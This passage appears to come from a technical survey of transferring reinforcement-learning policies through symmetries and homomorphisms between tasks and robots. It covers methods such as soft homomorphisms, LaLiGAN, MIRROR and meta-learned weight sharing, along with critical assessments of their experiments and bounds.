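The method needs exact equality, so if a robot's gripper works 80% of the time in one task and 81% in the other, the blocks split, which causes further splits elsewhere. It also needs a complete model of the new task. An agent with that model could solve the task by value iteration, so the map saves computing time but does not reduce the number of trials.

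### Matching variables by hand

An agent without a model needs another source of information to find a mapping. In *Using Homomorphisms to Transfer Options across Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Soni and Singh (2006) have the designer specify which state variables correspond. They justify this by saying that discovering homomorphisms is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP.

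The claim and partition refinement probably concern different problems, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Partition refinement constructs its own abstract MDP, while a transfer method may have to map the new task onto one particular old task. If every action follows one edge of a graph, finding that map means covering one graph with another, which is NP-complete even when the smaller graph has only four vertices, all joined to each other. Partition refinement also has to list all the states, and a task with thirty yes-or-no variables has about a billion of them.

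In Soni and Singh's method, several variables of the new task may correspond to one variable of the old task. For example, if the old task has one teammate to pass to and the new task has two, either of the two can be matched to the old teammate, which gives two possible state maps. Each map, together with the old policy, becomes an option, a ready-made behaviour that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. The agent learns by trial and error which option is useful in which state. Soni and Singh also drop the requirement that the rewards match, since an old policy may be useful for only part of the new task.

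Soni and Singh tested this on stacking blocks of three shapes, where the new task was to reverse a stack of seven blocks, and averaged the results over thirty runs. Transfer from reversing a smaller stack sped up learning. When the old task was to lay all the blocks out on the table, a policy for six blocks helped most, but policies for three or four blocks made learning slower than starting from scratch. Soni and Singh suggest that the policies for few blocks apply in too many states and distract the learner.

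The other test was Keepaway, a simulated soccer exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from the other. Players who had learned with three keepers against two opponents moved to four against three. They needed about 30 minutes less training than players who started from scratch to reach an average possession of eight seconds, and both groups did equally well in the end. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

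### Replacing the map by probabilities

A map that sends each new state to exactly one old state may not exist, and searching through all such maps is slow. Sorg and Singh (2009), in *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, replace the map by probabilities. For each state s of the new task, fₛ(x) says how much s corresponds to the old state x, and these numbers add up to 1 over all x. Actions keep their names. With R₀ and P₀ for the rewards and transitions of the old task, a soft homomorphism has to satisfy two constraints for all s, a and x′:

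Σ fₛ(x) R₀(x, a) = R(s, a), with the sum over all x

Σ fₛ(x) P₀(x, a, x′) = Σ P(s, a, t) fₜ(x′), with the left sum over all x and the right sum over all t

Under the second constraint, translating a state into the old task and then taking a step there gives the same probabilities as taking the step in the new task and then translating. If each fₛ puts all its weight on one old state, the constraints become the two equations of an ordinary homomorphism.

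Sorg and Singh give an example in which only a soft map exists. The old task has two routes. On one, the agent reaches a state where one action leads to the goal and the other does not. On the other, it reaches a state where either action leads to the goal half the time. The new task has a single route to a state where the better action succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. No old state behaves like this, but a mixture of the first with weight 0.6 and the second with weight 0.4 does:

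0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

To transfer, the agent averages the old values, Q̂(s, a) = Σ fₛ(x) Q₀*(x, a). In the example this gives exactly the right values. In general, Sorg and Singh prove that

Q*(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + K ÷ (1 − γ).

K is the largest value, over all states s and all planning horizons, of the product of two numbers. The first is the probability that s does not correspond to its most likely old state. The second is the difference between the highest and lowest values, over all actions, among the old states to which s might correspond. K is zero if every state has a definite counterpart.

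The average can be too high but never too low, because it treats the agent as if it could find out which old state it is in before choosing an action. Suppose a new state corresponds half to an old state where only left reaches the goal and half to one where only right does. Either action succeeds half the time in the new state, so that state is worth 0.5. But the best action is worth 1 in each old state, so the averaged value one step earlier is γ instead of 0.5γ. The error disappears if the possible old states share a best action, which is why the example with the two routes works exactly.

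The bound is loose. In the left-or-right case K is 0.5, so for γ = 0.9 the bound allows an error of 5, while the true error is 0.45. The bound also assumes that the two constraints hold exactly.

Both constraints are linear in the numbers fₛ(x). Given models of both tasks, Sorg and Singh look for the nonnegative numbers that minimize the sum of squared constraint violations. This is a convex quadratic program, so a standard solver finds the global minimum in polynomial time. They tested it on a counter that goes up or down by one with probability 0.8 and gives a reward when its last three binary digits are zero. The agent sees only an arbitrary label for each count. The solver matched counters with up to 65,536 states to one with eight states within minutes, and found the exact map every time.

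Sorg and Singh also give a version for when the agent has no model of the new task. It adjusts fₛ a little after every step the agent takes in the new task. The old task was to reach the centre of a 10-by-10 grid, and in the new task a cat had to catch a randomly moving mouse in a continuous space. The cat took random actions, observed only its offset from the mouse, and ended up with a nearly optimal policy. But the training curves run to four million steps, and Sorg and Singh compare the result only with a random and a near-optimal policy, not with learning from scratch. They make no claims about data efficiency and say that the long training might be worthwhile over many tasks. A map that didn't depend on the reward would help, and Wolfe and Barto had already used decision trees to find such maps for ordinary homomorphisms.

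### Learning maps with neural networks

Robots with different bodies have different state variables, and researchers have used neural networks to map between them. They usually try to learn a map f from the new robot's states to the old robot's states, and a map g from the old robot's actions to the new robot's actions. In state s, the new robot then takes the action g(π(f(s))), where π is the old robot's policy. This has the same form as the transfer rule, with f in place of Lₕ and g in place of Kₕ⁻¹, but f and g need not belong to any group.

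Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, learn the maps from expert demonstrations of several tasks on both robots, without needing to pair up individual moments of the recordings. Training aims to make the combined policy imitate the new robot's own demonstrations, and to keep a discriminator network from telling translated movements of the new robot from real movements of the old one. After that, demonstrations of a further task on the old robot are enough for the new robot to attempt it without trials.

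Kim and colleagues checked the state maps on three pairs of tasks where they knew the correct map. The average error was 0.06 between two versions of a pendulum, 0.18 between a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and 0.09 between two views of a robot arm. The best competing method had errors of 0.72, 1.62 and 5.12. Kim and colleagues also trained on reaching for some goals, then transferred block pushing, letter tracing, and reaching for twelve new goals far from the old ones.

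Later tests of the method of Kim and colleagues were less favourable. *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning* (Watahiki, Iwase and colleagues, 2024) tested it in simulated mazes. The first test used two copies of the same simple agent, one with its two coordinates swapped and its actions reversed, so an exact and very simple map existed. The success rate was 71% in a small maze and 42% in a larger one. When the new agent was a four-legged robot instead, the success rate was 1% or less.

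Watahiki and colleagues think translating directly between very different bodies is too demanding. They train one policy for both robots on a shared internal representation, again from demonstrations on both. With the four-legged robot, the policy succeeded 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the maze and the version of the method. The results varied a lot between the nine runs, and the method did no better than Kim and colleagues' method in the small maze with the two simple agents. No method succeeded when the four-legged robot had to take a detour unlike anything in the training data.

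Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan (2024), in *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency*, learn maps between two robots without expert demonstrations, which are hard to collect. Instead, they record 1,000 trajectories of random movement on each robot. The maps must turn one robot's states into plausible states of the other, and translating there and back must return the original state. A map could meet both requirements and still swap two successive states, so they also train a network for each robot that predicts the action taken between two successive states. When they translate a movement to the other robot, the translated action must agree with the action that robot's network predicts from the two translated states.

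The experiments covered five pairs of simulated robots, with five random seeds per pair. The table gives the average scores of the transferred policy and the best earlier method, along with the original policy's score on its own robot.

| Old robot → new robot | Transferred | Best earlier method | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner → three legs | 1,981 | 1,362 | 6,773 |
| Swimmer → four links | 207 | 54 | 302 |
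| Four-legged robot → five legs | 872 | 671 | 4,320 |
| Jaco arm → Kinova3 arm | 11.3 | 8.5 | 45.3 |
| UR5e arm → Panda arm | 7.3 | 6.9 | 46.0 |

The method clearly beat the earlier one in the three locomotion tasks, but the differences for the two arms were within the noise. Apart from the swimmer, the new robots reached less than a third of the original score. More data helped only a little, probably because a robot that moves at random rarely gets into the states that a good runner passes through. With twenty times as many trajectories, the three-legged runner scored 2,283.

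Data without rewards also isn't enough to choose between maps that differ by a symmetry of the dynamics. If a robot's body is the same at the front and back, a map that turns it around fits data from random movements as well as one that doesn't, but using the map that turns it around to transfer a forward-running policy would make the robot run backward.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, use the reward directly. Their agent has the old task's Q-function, Q₀, and practises in the new task. It looks for a state map φ and an action map ψ that make Q₀ satisfy the Bellman equation on the new task's data, by minimizing the average of

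(r + γ Q₀(φ(s′), ψ(a′)) − Q₀(φ(s), ψ(a)))²,

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the current policy would take there. If the loss is zero on all state-action pairs, the translated Q₀ is the correct Q-function of the current policy. A small average loss is weaker evidence. If rewards are rare, a map that sends everything to one old state with value near zero also has a small loss, and it is useless.

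The old task may be a poor guide, so the agent also learns a Q-function for the new task from scratch and acts on a weighted average of the two. The weight of the translated function is

α = e_new ÷ (e_old + e_new),

where e_old and e_new are the Bellman errors of the translated function and the new one. If these are 0.1 and 0.3, the translated function gets a weight of 0.75. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policies fall short of optimal on average, which shrinks as the weighted errors shrink. It is no practical guarantee, because for γ = 0.9 the errors enter with a factor of at least 2,000 times the number of state-action pairs.

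Chen and colleagues compared their agent with soft actor-critic, a standard method, which learned from scratch. They used five pairs of tasks, with five random seeds each. To reach a fixed score, their agent needed 44% to 73% of the steps that soft actor-critic needed. In the best case, a navigation task, it needed 218,000 steps instead of 490,000. The transfer is therefore far from zero-shot, and the method roughly doubles the computing time.

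They also tried bad sources. In one test, the old task was to make a four-legged robot run forward and the new task was to make it run backward. When they fixed the maps so that they changed nothing, the old values were misleading and α stayed low. When the agent could learn the maps, α was high, as hoped, because the robot is symmetric from front to back and an exact map exists. A source policy that scored 1,000 instead of about 7,000 also got a low weight. Using a hopping robot as the source for a table-wiping task did not hurt the agent's performance.

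### Why a map between two tasks may not fit a third

Zhu et al. and Chen et al. each fit one map to a single pair of robots or tasks. Their results don't show whether the map would be useful for another task, and in general it might not be.

Kim and colleagues analyse this for the case where the third task is another job for the same two robots. Many maps may fit a single job, because the conditions for a fit constrain a map only at the states and actions that occur in optimal behaviour. If both robots have only reached for objects on the right, the data do not determine how the map should treat objects on the left. Kim and colleagues call two pairs of tasks "joint alignable" if a single map fits both pairs. Each further training task rules out maps that fitted the earlier ones by chance, so a map that fits all of them is more likely to fit the next. They leave open how to choose a small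 but sufficient set of training tasks.

When tasks differ in their goals, a map can be exactly right for one pair and still suggest the wrong family. In the navigation task, the quarter turn and the slide both take the goal (0, 1) to the base goal (1, 0), but they imply different locations for other goals. Starting from (1, 0) and applying each map in reverse twice, the turn leads to (−1, 0) and the slide to (−1, 2). No amount of data from the first two tasks can decide between them, but a third training task with its goal at (−1, 0) would favour the turn. Methods that look for the group itself therefore train on several tasks at once.

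## How can a group's effect on states and actions be learned from recorded data?

The transfer rule needs two maps for each group element h: Lₕ for states and Kₕ for actions. If an agent observes coordinates, these may be small matrices. If it observes camera images, they are hard to write down, because how a drawer's image changes when the drawer is turned depends on the drawer's shape and the camera's position. Several methods learn the maps from recorded transitions or use the transitions to check guessed maps.

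Most of these methods work on one task at a time, so they find symmetries within a task. They can still be useful for transfer when the recordings cover a family of tasks. For example, recordings of drawers at many angles come from a single MDP that merges the drawer tasks, and a symmetry within that MDP maps one drawer task onto another.

### Testing a guess

The easiest case is when someone already suspects a particular symmetry. In *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021) take a transformation of whole transitions (s, a, s′) proposed by an expert, then test it on a batch of recorded transitions. They assume deterministic transitions and don't check the rewards.

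For discrete states, one method tests a proposed regularity by transforming every recorded transition and computing the share ν of the results that also occur in the batch. If ν exceeds a threshold, the method adds the transformed transitions to the batch and learns a model of the task from all of them. On a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around, ν was 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for three true regularities and 0.0 for each of three false ones. Adding the transformed data improved the learned model for each true regularity and worsened it for each false one.

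The regularity with ν = 0.6 was that making a move and then the opposite move returns the agent to where it started. This regularity is not a symmetry in the sense of the first section, because it swaps a state with the next state. It helps an agent predict transitions, but it can't turn a policy for one task into a policy for another.

Even a true symmetry scores well below 1 because ν also depends on how much of the task the recordings cover. In a deterministic task, the image of a transition under a true symmetry is in the batch exactly when the batch contains the transformed state-action pair, so ν is the share of transformed pairs that the batch includes. Counting only the transformed pairs that appear in the batch would give a sharper test, since a true symmetry would then score 1 if there are any.

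With continuous states, a transformed transition almost never coincides with a recorded one. Angelotti and colleagues therefore train a normalizing flow, a network that gives a probability density for any transition, and define ν as the share of transformed transitions whose density exceeds the 10th percentile of the recorded transitions' densities. They tested this on pole balancing and on Acrobot, in which a motor at the joint of a hanging two-part arm has to swing the tip upwards. Each test used 1,000 transitions from random actions, and they repeated each test five times.

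| Task | Transformation | True symmetry of the dynamics? | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | mirror everything | yes | 0.80 |
| Pole balancing | shift the cart sideways | yes | 0.25 |
| Pole balancing | swap only the actions | no | 0.00 |
| Acrobot | mirror everything | yes | 0.86 |
| Acrobot | reverse only the motor's torque | no | 0.35 |

A threshold of 0.3 would accept Acrobot's false symmetry and reject the cart's sideways shift. Reversing the torque changes only one of the thirteen numbers that describe an Acrobot transition, so the result stays close to recorded data. Shifting the cart probably moves it to positions that are rare in the recordings.

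A false symmetry can increase a model's error much more than a true one reduces it. In pole balancing, adding the mirrored transitions lowered the model's mean squared error by about 0.0004, while adding transitions in which the first state was mirrored but the next was not raised it by about 0.1. In Acrobot, the true symmetry gave no measurable improvement.

### Matching situations by their rewards

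Mahajan and Tulabandhula (2017), in *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, need no expert guess. Their agent records which sequences of rewards follow each state-action pair and treats two pairs as symmetric if the sequences are similar enough. The similarity is

(number of sequences the pairs have in common) ÷ √(n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sequences recorded for each pair. Suppose both pairs have occurred ten times. After the first, the next two rewards were 0 and 1 six times, and 0 and 0 four times. After the second, each of the two sequences followed five times. The pairs have 5 + 4 = 9 sequences in common, so the similarity is 0.9. An extra term in the training loss then pushes the Q-values of matched pairs toward each other.

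Mahajan and Tulabandhula prove that the similarity of symmetric pairs tends to 1 as the number of episodes grows, if episodes start in uniformly random states and the agent follows a symmetric policy. An agent in the middle of training usually doesn't follow such a policy. Pairs without any symmetry can also have a similarity of 1. In pole balancing, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, so nearly all short reward sequences look the same.

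To get round this, Mahajan and Tulabandhula add a bonus that grows as the cart and pole get closer to rest in the centre. The bonus depends only on the squares of the four state variables, so mirror-image states get the same bonus. The designer therefore gives the agent a strong hint about the symmetry it is meant to discover. The bonus also stays the same when only one variable changes sign, which is not a symmetry, so the agent has to use the rewards that follow to rule out such matches.

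With these bonuses, the average reward per episode in pole balancing was 229 to 263 across six settings of the method's parameters, compared with 82 to 115 for a standard deep Q-network, which learns Q-values with a neural network. In grid worlds, the agent found the optimal policy in 31 to 54 episodes, while an agent without symmetry needed 136 to 275. But the method only produces a list of matched pairs, not a map that an agent could apply to states it has never visited.

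### Maps that preserve the distribution of the data

To find the map itself, a program can search for transformations that leave the distribution of the recorded data unchanged. *SymmetryGAN* (Desai, Nachman and Thaler, 2021) does this for particle physics data. It transforms the data and trains a discriminator network to tell the transformed data from the originals. When the discriminator can do no better than guess, the transformation preserves the distribution.

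Desai and colleagues point out that preserving the data's distribution is too weak a condition for a symmetry. Any continuous distribution of a single number is preserved by the map that swaps each value with the one at the opposite percentile, such as the 10th with the 90th, and applying this map twice returns the original value. If waiting times for a bus follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, the map swaps 1 minute with about 23.5 minutes, which isn't a meaningful symmetry of bus traffic. Desai and colleagues therefore require the map to preserve a second, reference distribution too. They choose the uniform distribution, which leaves only maps that preserve volume, and they search among the linear ones.

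The method of *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (2023), called LieGAN, learns whole continuous groups. It trains the generators, the matrices whose exponentials make up the group, and samples group elements from them to transform the data. Its maps are still linear, which is too simple for images. Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery*, therefore put an encoder E before the matrix and a decoder D after it. In their method, LaLiGAN, a group element transforms x into

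D(exp(wL) E(x)),

where L is a generator and w determines how far to move. E turns the data into a short list of numbers, the code, and D turns a code back into data. These maps form a valid group action if decoding undoes encoding on the data, and if the transformed codes are again codes of possible data. A reconstruction loss trains for the first condition, and a discriminator that compares codes before and after the transformation trains for the second.

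One test used a simulated chemical reaction in which waves spread through a two-dimensional medium. Each snapshot has 10,000 numbers, and the code has two. The learned generator was

L = (0.06, −3.07; 3.05, −0.04),

with the rows separated by a semicolon. This is almost exactly a multiple of the generator of rotations, (0, −1; 1, 0).

Yang and colleagues also found two ways training can fail. If all codes lie on the line where both coordinates are equal, the generator (2, −2; −1, 1) sends them all to zero, so its exponentials leave the codes unchanged and the discriminator can't distinguish the transformed codes from the originals. To prevent this, they force the coordinates of the code to differ. If the codes form a circle around the point (1, 1), rotations about the origin don't preserve it, so they first subtract each batch's mean.

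None of these systems contains an agent, so some of the discovered symmetries are less informative than they look. Moving a closed system forward along its own path is always a symmetry of its dynamics, since advancing it by one second and then by two gives the same state as the reverse order. In a predator-prey model, one of the two generators that Yang and colleagues discovered only moves the system along its path, so it does not relate one task to another.

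### Learning what a rotation does to images and commands

*MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design of LaLiGAN to robots. It takes the group as given, namely the rotations in the plane of a table, and learns how each rotation changes the camera image and the robot's command. It learns this from recorded tuples (o, a, o′, r) of image, command, next image and reward.

1. An autoencoder learns to compress each image into 16 numbers, z, and to reconstruct the image from them. After that, its weights stay fixed.
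2. A second encoder turns z into a code of 64 numbers, 32 of which form 16 pairs. To apply a rotation by θ, MIRROR rotates every pair by θ as if it were a point in the plane and leaves the other 32 numbers alone. A decoder turns the result back into 16 numbers. Commands have their own encoder and decoder, with four pairs and eight numbers that stay the same.
3. A discriminator learns to tell recorded tuples (z, a, z′, r) from transformed ones, in which the same θ acts on both images and the command and the reward stays the same. The encoders and decoders of step 2 learn to make this impossible.
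4. Three further losses train the maps to behave like a group action.
5. A penalty discourages maps that leave the images as they are.

The discriminator must be given whole tuples, because images and commands could each look plausible on their own without matching each other. If the map rotated the image of the drawer by 90 degrees but left the command unchanged, the transformed tuple would show the drawer opening even though the robot pulled sideways.

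Let Φ(θ, t) be the tuple t after a rotation by θ. The three losses of step 4 are the mean squared differences between the two sides of these equations:

Identity: Φ(0, t) = t

Composition: Φ(θ₂, Φ(θ₁, t)) = Φ(θ₁ + θ₂, t)

Inverse: Φ(−θ, Φ(θ, t)) = t

A map that never changes anything satisfies all three and also fools the discriminator perfectly. The penalty in step 5 discourages such maps by growing with the cosine similarity between z and its transformed version, and it has a tenth of the weight of the other terms. If the recordings contained no symmetry, this penalty could push the maps toward a false symmetry.

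### Why composition needs its own loss

The identity and inverse equations don't guarantee composition. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a rotation by θ acts on a number x by adding sin θ. A rotation by 0 adds nothing, and a rotation by −θ subtracts what the rotation by θ added, so both equations hold. But two quarter turns add 1 + 1 = 2, while a half turn adds sin 180° = 0.

The composition and identity equations together imply the inverse equation, because rotating by θ and then by −θ is the same as rotating by 0. Similarly, the composition and inverse equations imply the identity equation. The composition equation alone implies neither, because a map that sends everything to one fixed point satisfies it.

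In MIRROR, rotating the pairs of a code is exact, so the errors arise between two rotations. After the first, the decoder turns the code's 64 numbers into 16, and the encoder has to recover the code from those 16 before the second. Several codes may decode to the same 16 numbers, so the encoder may return a different code, and the second rotation then gives a different result. The identity loss doesn't prevent this because it trains decoding to undo encoding, not the reverse.

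### How well MIRROR worked

Liu and colleagues tested MIRROR on four robot-arm tasks simulated in Robosuite: opening a drawer, closing a drawer, dropping a cube into a pot and lifting a hammer. For each task, a scripted controller produced 100,000 tuples for training and 10,000 for evaluation, and they trained with three random seeds. They compared MIRROR with LaLiGAN and SymmetryGAN (which they call SymGAN), adapting both to tuples and giving them the same networks. Their version of SymGAN uses only the discriminator, and their version of LaLiGAN adds the identity loss.

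The table gives the average errors over the four tasks. "Distribution" is the distance between the original and the transformed data.

| Method | Distribution | Identity | Composition | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 0.157 | 0.317 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| Adapted LaLiGAN | 0.329 | 0.296 | 1.838 | 1.476 |
| Adapted SymGAN | 0.237 | 1.954 | 1.994 | 1.198 |
| MIRROR without discriminator | 1.701 | 0.156 | 3.394 | 5.131 |
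| MIRROR without identity loss | 0.162 | 0.483 | 0.818 | 0.814 |
| MIRROR without composition loss | 0.174 | 0.325 | 1.134 | 0.788 |
| MIRROR without inverse loss | 0.164 | 0.337 | 0.813 | 0.826 |

The composition loss seems to account for most of the drop in composition error, from 1.838 to 0.813, because it is the main difference between the adapted LaLiGAN and the version without the inverse loss. Adding the inverse loss lowers the error to 0.717, but this further drop is within the variation between runs. This is consistent with the algebra, since the inverse equation follows from the other two. The discriminator matters most, because without it the maps produce images and commands unlike any in the recordings.

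The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LaLiGAN, because the adapted version's discriminator compares decoded tuples. The original discriminator compares codes, which pushes transformed codes to stay among the codes of real data and so makes composition work. MIRROR's maps are also only roughly a group action, since their composition error is more than twice their identity error.

Liu and colleagues then used the maps for behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded commands. Their policy transforms the current image with 16 equally spaced rotations, predicts a command for each result, maps each command back with the inverse rotation and averages them. The policy would be exactly equivariant under these rotations if the maps were an exact group action and mapping an average of commands gave the average of the mapped commands. The table shows success rates in per cent. "Rotated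 picture" is a hand-specified symmetry that rotates the image itself and the horizontal part of the command.

| Symmetry used | Drawer opening | Drawer closing | Cube dropping | Hammer lifting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| MIRROR | 71.7 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Rotated picture | 64.7 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 79.3 |
| Adapted LaLiGAN | 65.3 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 61.3 | 71.2 |
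| Adapted SymGAN | 66.3 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 49.8 | 71.0 |

Most of MIRROR's gain comes from the cube and the hammer. Averaging many predictions does not seem to explain the gain by itself, because the adapted LaLiGAN and SymGAN average just as many and do worse than using no symmetry. MIRROR's mean success also rose from 80.2% with two rotations to 85.1% with 16, whereas the mean success of the other two methods fell. Liu and colleagues trained and tested each policy on the same task, so the gain is evidence of better learning within a task, not of transfer to an unseen one.

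They also ran a policy on a real arm without further training. Out of 20 attempts at each task, it succeeded 13 times at opening the drawer, 19 at closing it, 9 at dropping the cube and 16 at lifting the hammer. They ran no policy without symmetry on the real arm, so it's unclear whether MIRROR helped there. In simulation with the same kind of input, MIRROR raised the mean from 77.7% to 82.0%. The input was a height map seen from above plus a mask marking the object. This is an easier case than the slanted camera view, because turning the scene simply turns the map, and a designer could have written that image transformation by hand.

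### Unnamed transformations inside a value network

MIRROR can't identify which group applies. Liu and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, because the geometry of a task usually makes the group obvious. That is plausible for objects on a table, but less so for a device whose buttons change function.

Zhang, Fang and Lan (2026), in *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes*, fix only the number of transformations, K. Their agent trains an ordinary Q-network, which turns a state into a list of features z and then turns z into one value per action. At the same time it learns K pairs of matrices. Wₖ transforms the features, and Πₖ relabels the actions. Πₖ is a softened permutation, with entries between 0 and 1 and rows and columns that each add up to 1. A loss pushes the network and the matrices toward

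Q(z) = Πₖᵀ Q(Wₖ z),

where Q(z) is the list of all action values. In the corridor with rewards at both ends, Wₖ could learn to reflect the features of a cell and Πₖ to swap the values of left and right. Weights reduce the loss in states where a symmetry seems to fail.

Other penalties encourage the matrices to form a group. The first pair should be the identity, and the product of any two pairs and the inverse of each pair should be close to some pair in the list. A diversity term keeps the pairs from all becoming the same.

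One penalty works against this aim. It is meant to make some small power of each matrix equal the identity, as the fourth power of a quarter turn does, but it adds up the errors for every power in a chosen set. If the set contains 2 and 3, only the identity has zero error, because W² = I and W³ = I imply W = I. If it contains 2 and 4, the penalty rules out quarter turns. Using the smallest error instead of the sum would solve the problem.

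Another weakness is that the loss uses only the network's values, not the transitions or rewards. If the values depend only on the first of two features, a matrix that flips the second satisfies the equation exactly, whether or not the task has that symmetry. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that the matrices recover the true symmetry if the network is expressive enough and the penalties are strong enough, but the theorem would need a further condition to exclude this case.

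Zhang and colleagues' method combines the symmetry part with a second part that keeps the estimated values of different states in a consistent order. In a grid world with rotated and mirrored layouts, the full method reached a final return of −137, compared with −144 for the symmetry part alone, −153 for the ordering part alone and −165 for the better of two established methods. In a task where the functions of six buttons change from episode to episode, the full method scored 3.7. The symmetry part alone scored 2.2 there, below the ordering part's 2.8, although the task was designed to test the relabelling of actions.

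Some of the comparisons are weak. In pole balancing, the two established methods ended with returns of 9.8 and 9.4, about what an agent gets by always pushing in the same direction, so they had probably learned nothing.

### What the recordings have to contain

A method that compares distributions can reject a true symmetry because of how the recordings came about. The probability of a recorded transition is a product of three factors:

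p(s, a, s′) = d(s) × β(a | s) × P(s, a, s′)

Here d(s) is how often state s appears in the recordings, and β is the policy that chose the actions. A symmetry of the MDP makes only P invariant. Both d and β depend on where the episodes start and who controls the agent.

If the recordings from the corridor with rewards at both ends come from an agent that always steps right, they contain the steps from 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. The reflection turns these into steps from 4 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, none of which occur in the recordings. The reflection is an exact symmetry of the corridor, but a discriminator would tell the two sets apart without error, and Angelotti and colleagues' test would give ν = 0.

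The scripted controller in Liu and colleagues' experiments largely avoids this problem. It moves to points defined relative to the drawer or the hammer, so it does the same thing at every angle. Recordings of people steering a robot by hand may be less even, for instance if the people avoid awkward angles. If every recording shows the drawer at the same angle, the discriminator has nothing to match, and Liu and colleagues warn that the maps may then collapse toward the identity.

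Lopsided recordings are less of a problem if the designer already knows the symmetry. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) deals with agents that learn from fixed recordings without further practice. In one experiment, the recordings came from a single version of a reaching task, and training the agent on copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees as well improved its performance in testing. A loss that penalized differences between the agent's outputs for original and rotated data did as well or better. Known symmetries can thus fill gaps in the data, but an agent can't discover a symmetry from missing data.

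Recording several tasks is one way to get the variation. Liu and colleagues learned separate maps for each of their four tasks, although the same rotation of the table underlies all four. At least the command maps should agree across tasks, since in every task they mainly changed the horizontal part of the command. But rotating the code by 90 degrees need not turn the scene by 90 degrees, and nothing in the training makes a given angle have the same effect in the drawer task as in the hammer task.

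## How can a set of training tasks reveal the group that relates them?

Training on several tasks together can give a transformation the same meaning in all of them, because one structure has to fit every task. Zhou, Knowles and Finn (2020), in *Meta-Learning Symmetries by Reparameterization*, look for that structure in a neural network's weights, while Nitschke and Talebi look for it in the transformations that map one task to another.

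### A weight pattern that all tasks share

Building a symmetry into a layer means making some of its weights equal. Zhou and colleagues want the network to learn which ones. They write the weights of a layer, row by row, as one long list and factor it:

list of weights = U v

The symmetry matrix U determines which weights share a value, and the filter v holds the values. For the reflection that swaps a layer's two inputs and its two outputs, with semicolons between rows,

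U = (1, 0; 0, 1; 0, 1; 1, 0) gives the weight matrix W = (v₁, v₂; v₂, v₁).

The top half of this U is the identity and the bottom half swaps the two entries of v, so U contains the whole group. The layer is therefore equivariant for any v. Zhou and colleagues prove that a suitable U exists for every finite group.

All tasks share U, but each has its own v. Every training task comes with training examples and separate validation examples, and learning alternates between two updates:

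Inner: v′ = v − α × (gradient of the loss on the training examples with respect to v)

Outer: U ← U − η × (gradient of the loss of U and v′ on the validation examples with respect to U)

Here α and η are step sizes. The inner update fits the filter v to one task and leaves U unchanged. The outer update changes U so that the fitted filter makes better predictions on examples that were not used to fit it. These separate examples are needed because a symmetry restricts the layer, which can't reduce the error on examples the layer can already fit but can help with new ones. In a new task, the learner freezes U and fits only v.

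Zhou and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. In the simplest problem, each task had its own filter of three numbers, which slid along a random input of length 70. A fully connected layer for this problem has 68 × 70 = 4,760 weights, and it had to learn each new task from one example. In a harder problem, the filter varied with position, so the translation symmetry held only partly. The table gives the mean squared error on new tasks. MAML, a standard method, learns starting weights from which a few gradient steps fit a new task.

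| Method | Exact symmetry | Partial symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, fully connected layer | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| MAML, convolution (translation built in) | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Learned U | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Learned U, without separate validation examples | 3.2 | 0.86 |

The exact-symmetry problem had 400 training tasks with two examples each, and the partial-symmetry problem had 800 with four each. With 20 examples per task, the version in the last row had an error of only 0.12 on the exact problem, so the validation examples matter most when each task has little data. In a problem with 45-degree rotations and 8,000 training tasks, a layer with a learned U had an error of 0.004, compared with 0.504 for an ordinary convolution layer.

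The gains were smaller on real images. Zhou and colleagues rotated, flipped and resized only the validation images, so the network had to learn from the outer loop that these changes don't affect an image's class. With five classes and five examples of each, the learned U reached 65.2% accuracy on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs, compared with 54.5% to 63.2% for five alternatives. On handwritten characters with 20 classes, another method was slightly better.

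A full U has one row per weight and one column per filter entry, which would be too large for these networks, so Zhou and colleagues replaced it with smaller matrices. For a fully connected layer this gives W = U₁VU₂ᵀ, where V usually has as many entries as W. This uses about three times the memory of an ordinary layer and weakens the guarantee of equivariance. The reflection pattern above includes the identity matrix (v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0), and U₁VU₂ᵀ can equal the identity only if U₁ and U₂ are invertible. If they are, U₁VU₂ᵀ can equal any weight matrix, so the layer need not be equivariant. The version for image filters has the same problem. In the image experiments, U could therefore steer the gradient steps toward symmetric weights but could not guarantee them.

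### What the shared pattern shows for control

All of these experiments are supervised learning, in which the examples contain the right answers. A policy network could use the same factoring. In the navigation task, where the best action is z − s, a linear policy with a constant term has six weights:

W = (−1, 0, z₁; 0, −1, z₂)

Only the last column differs between goals. A learned U could therefore reduce the six weights to three filter entries, one of which scales the part that all tasks share and should stay at 1. One recorded best action at the origin would determine the other two. But an agent in a new task receives rewards rather than best actions, so it would have to estimate the inner gradient from trials, and that estimate would be much noisier.

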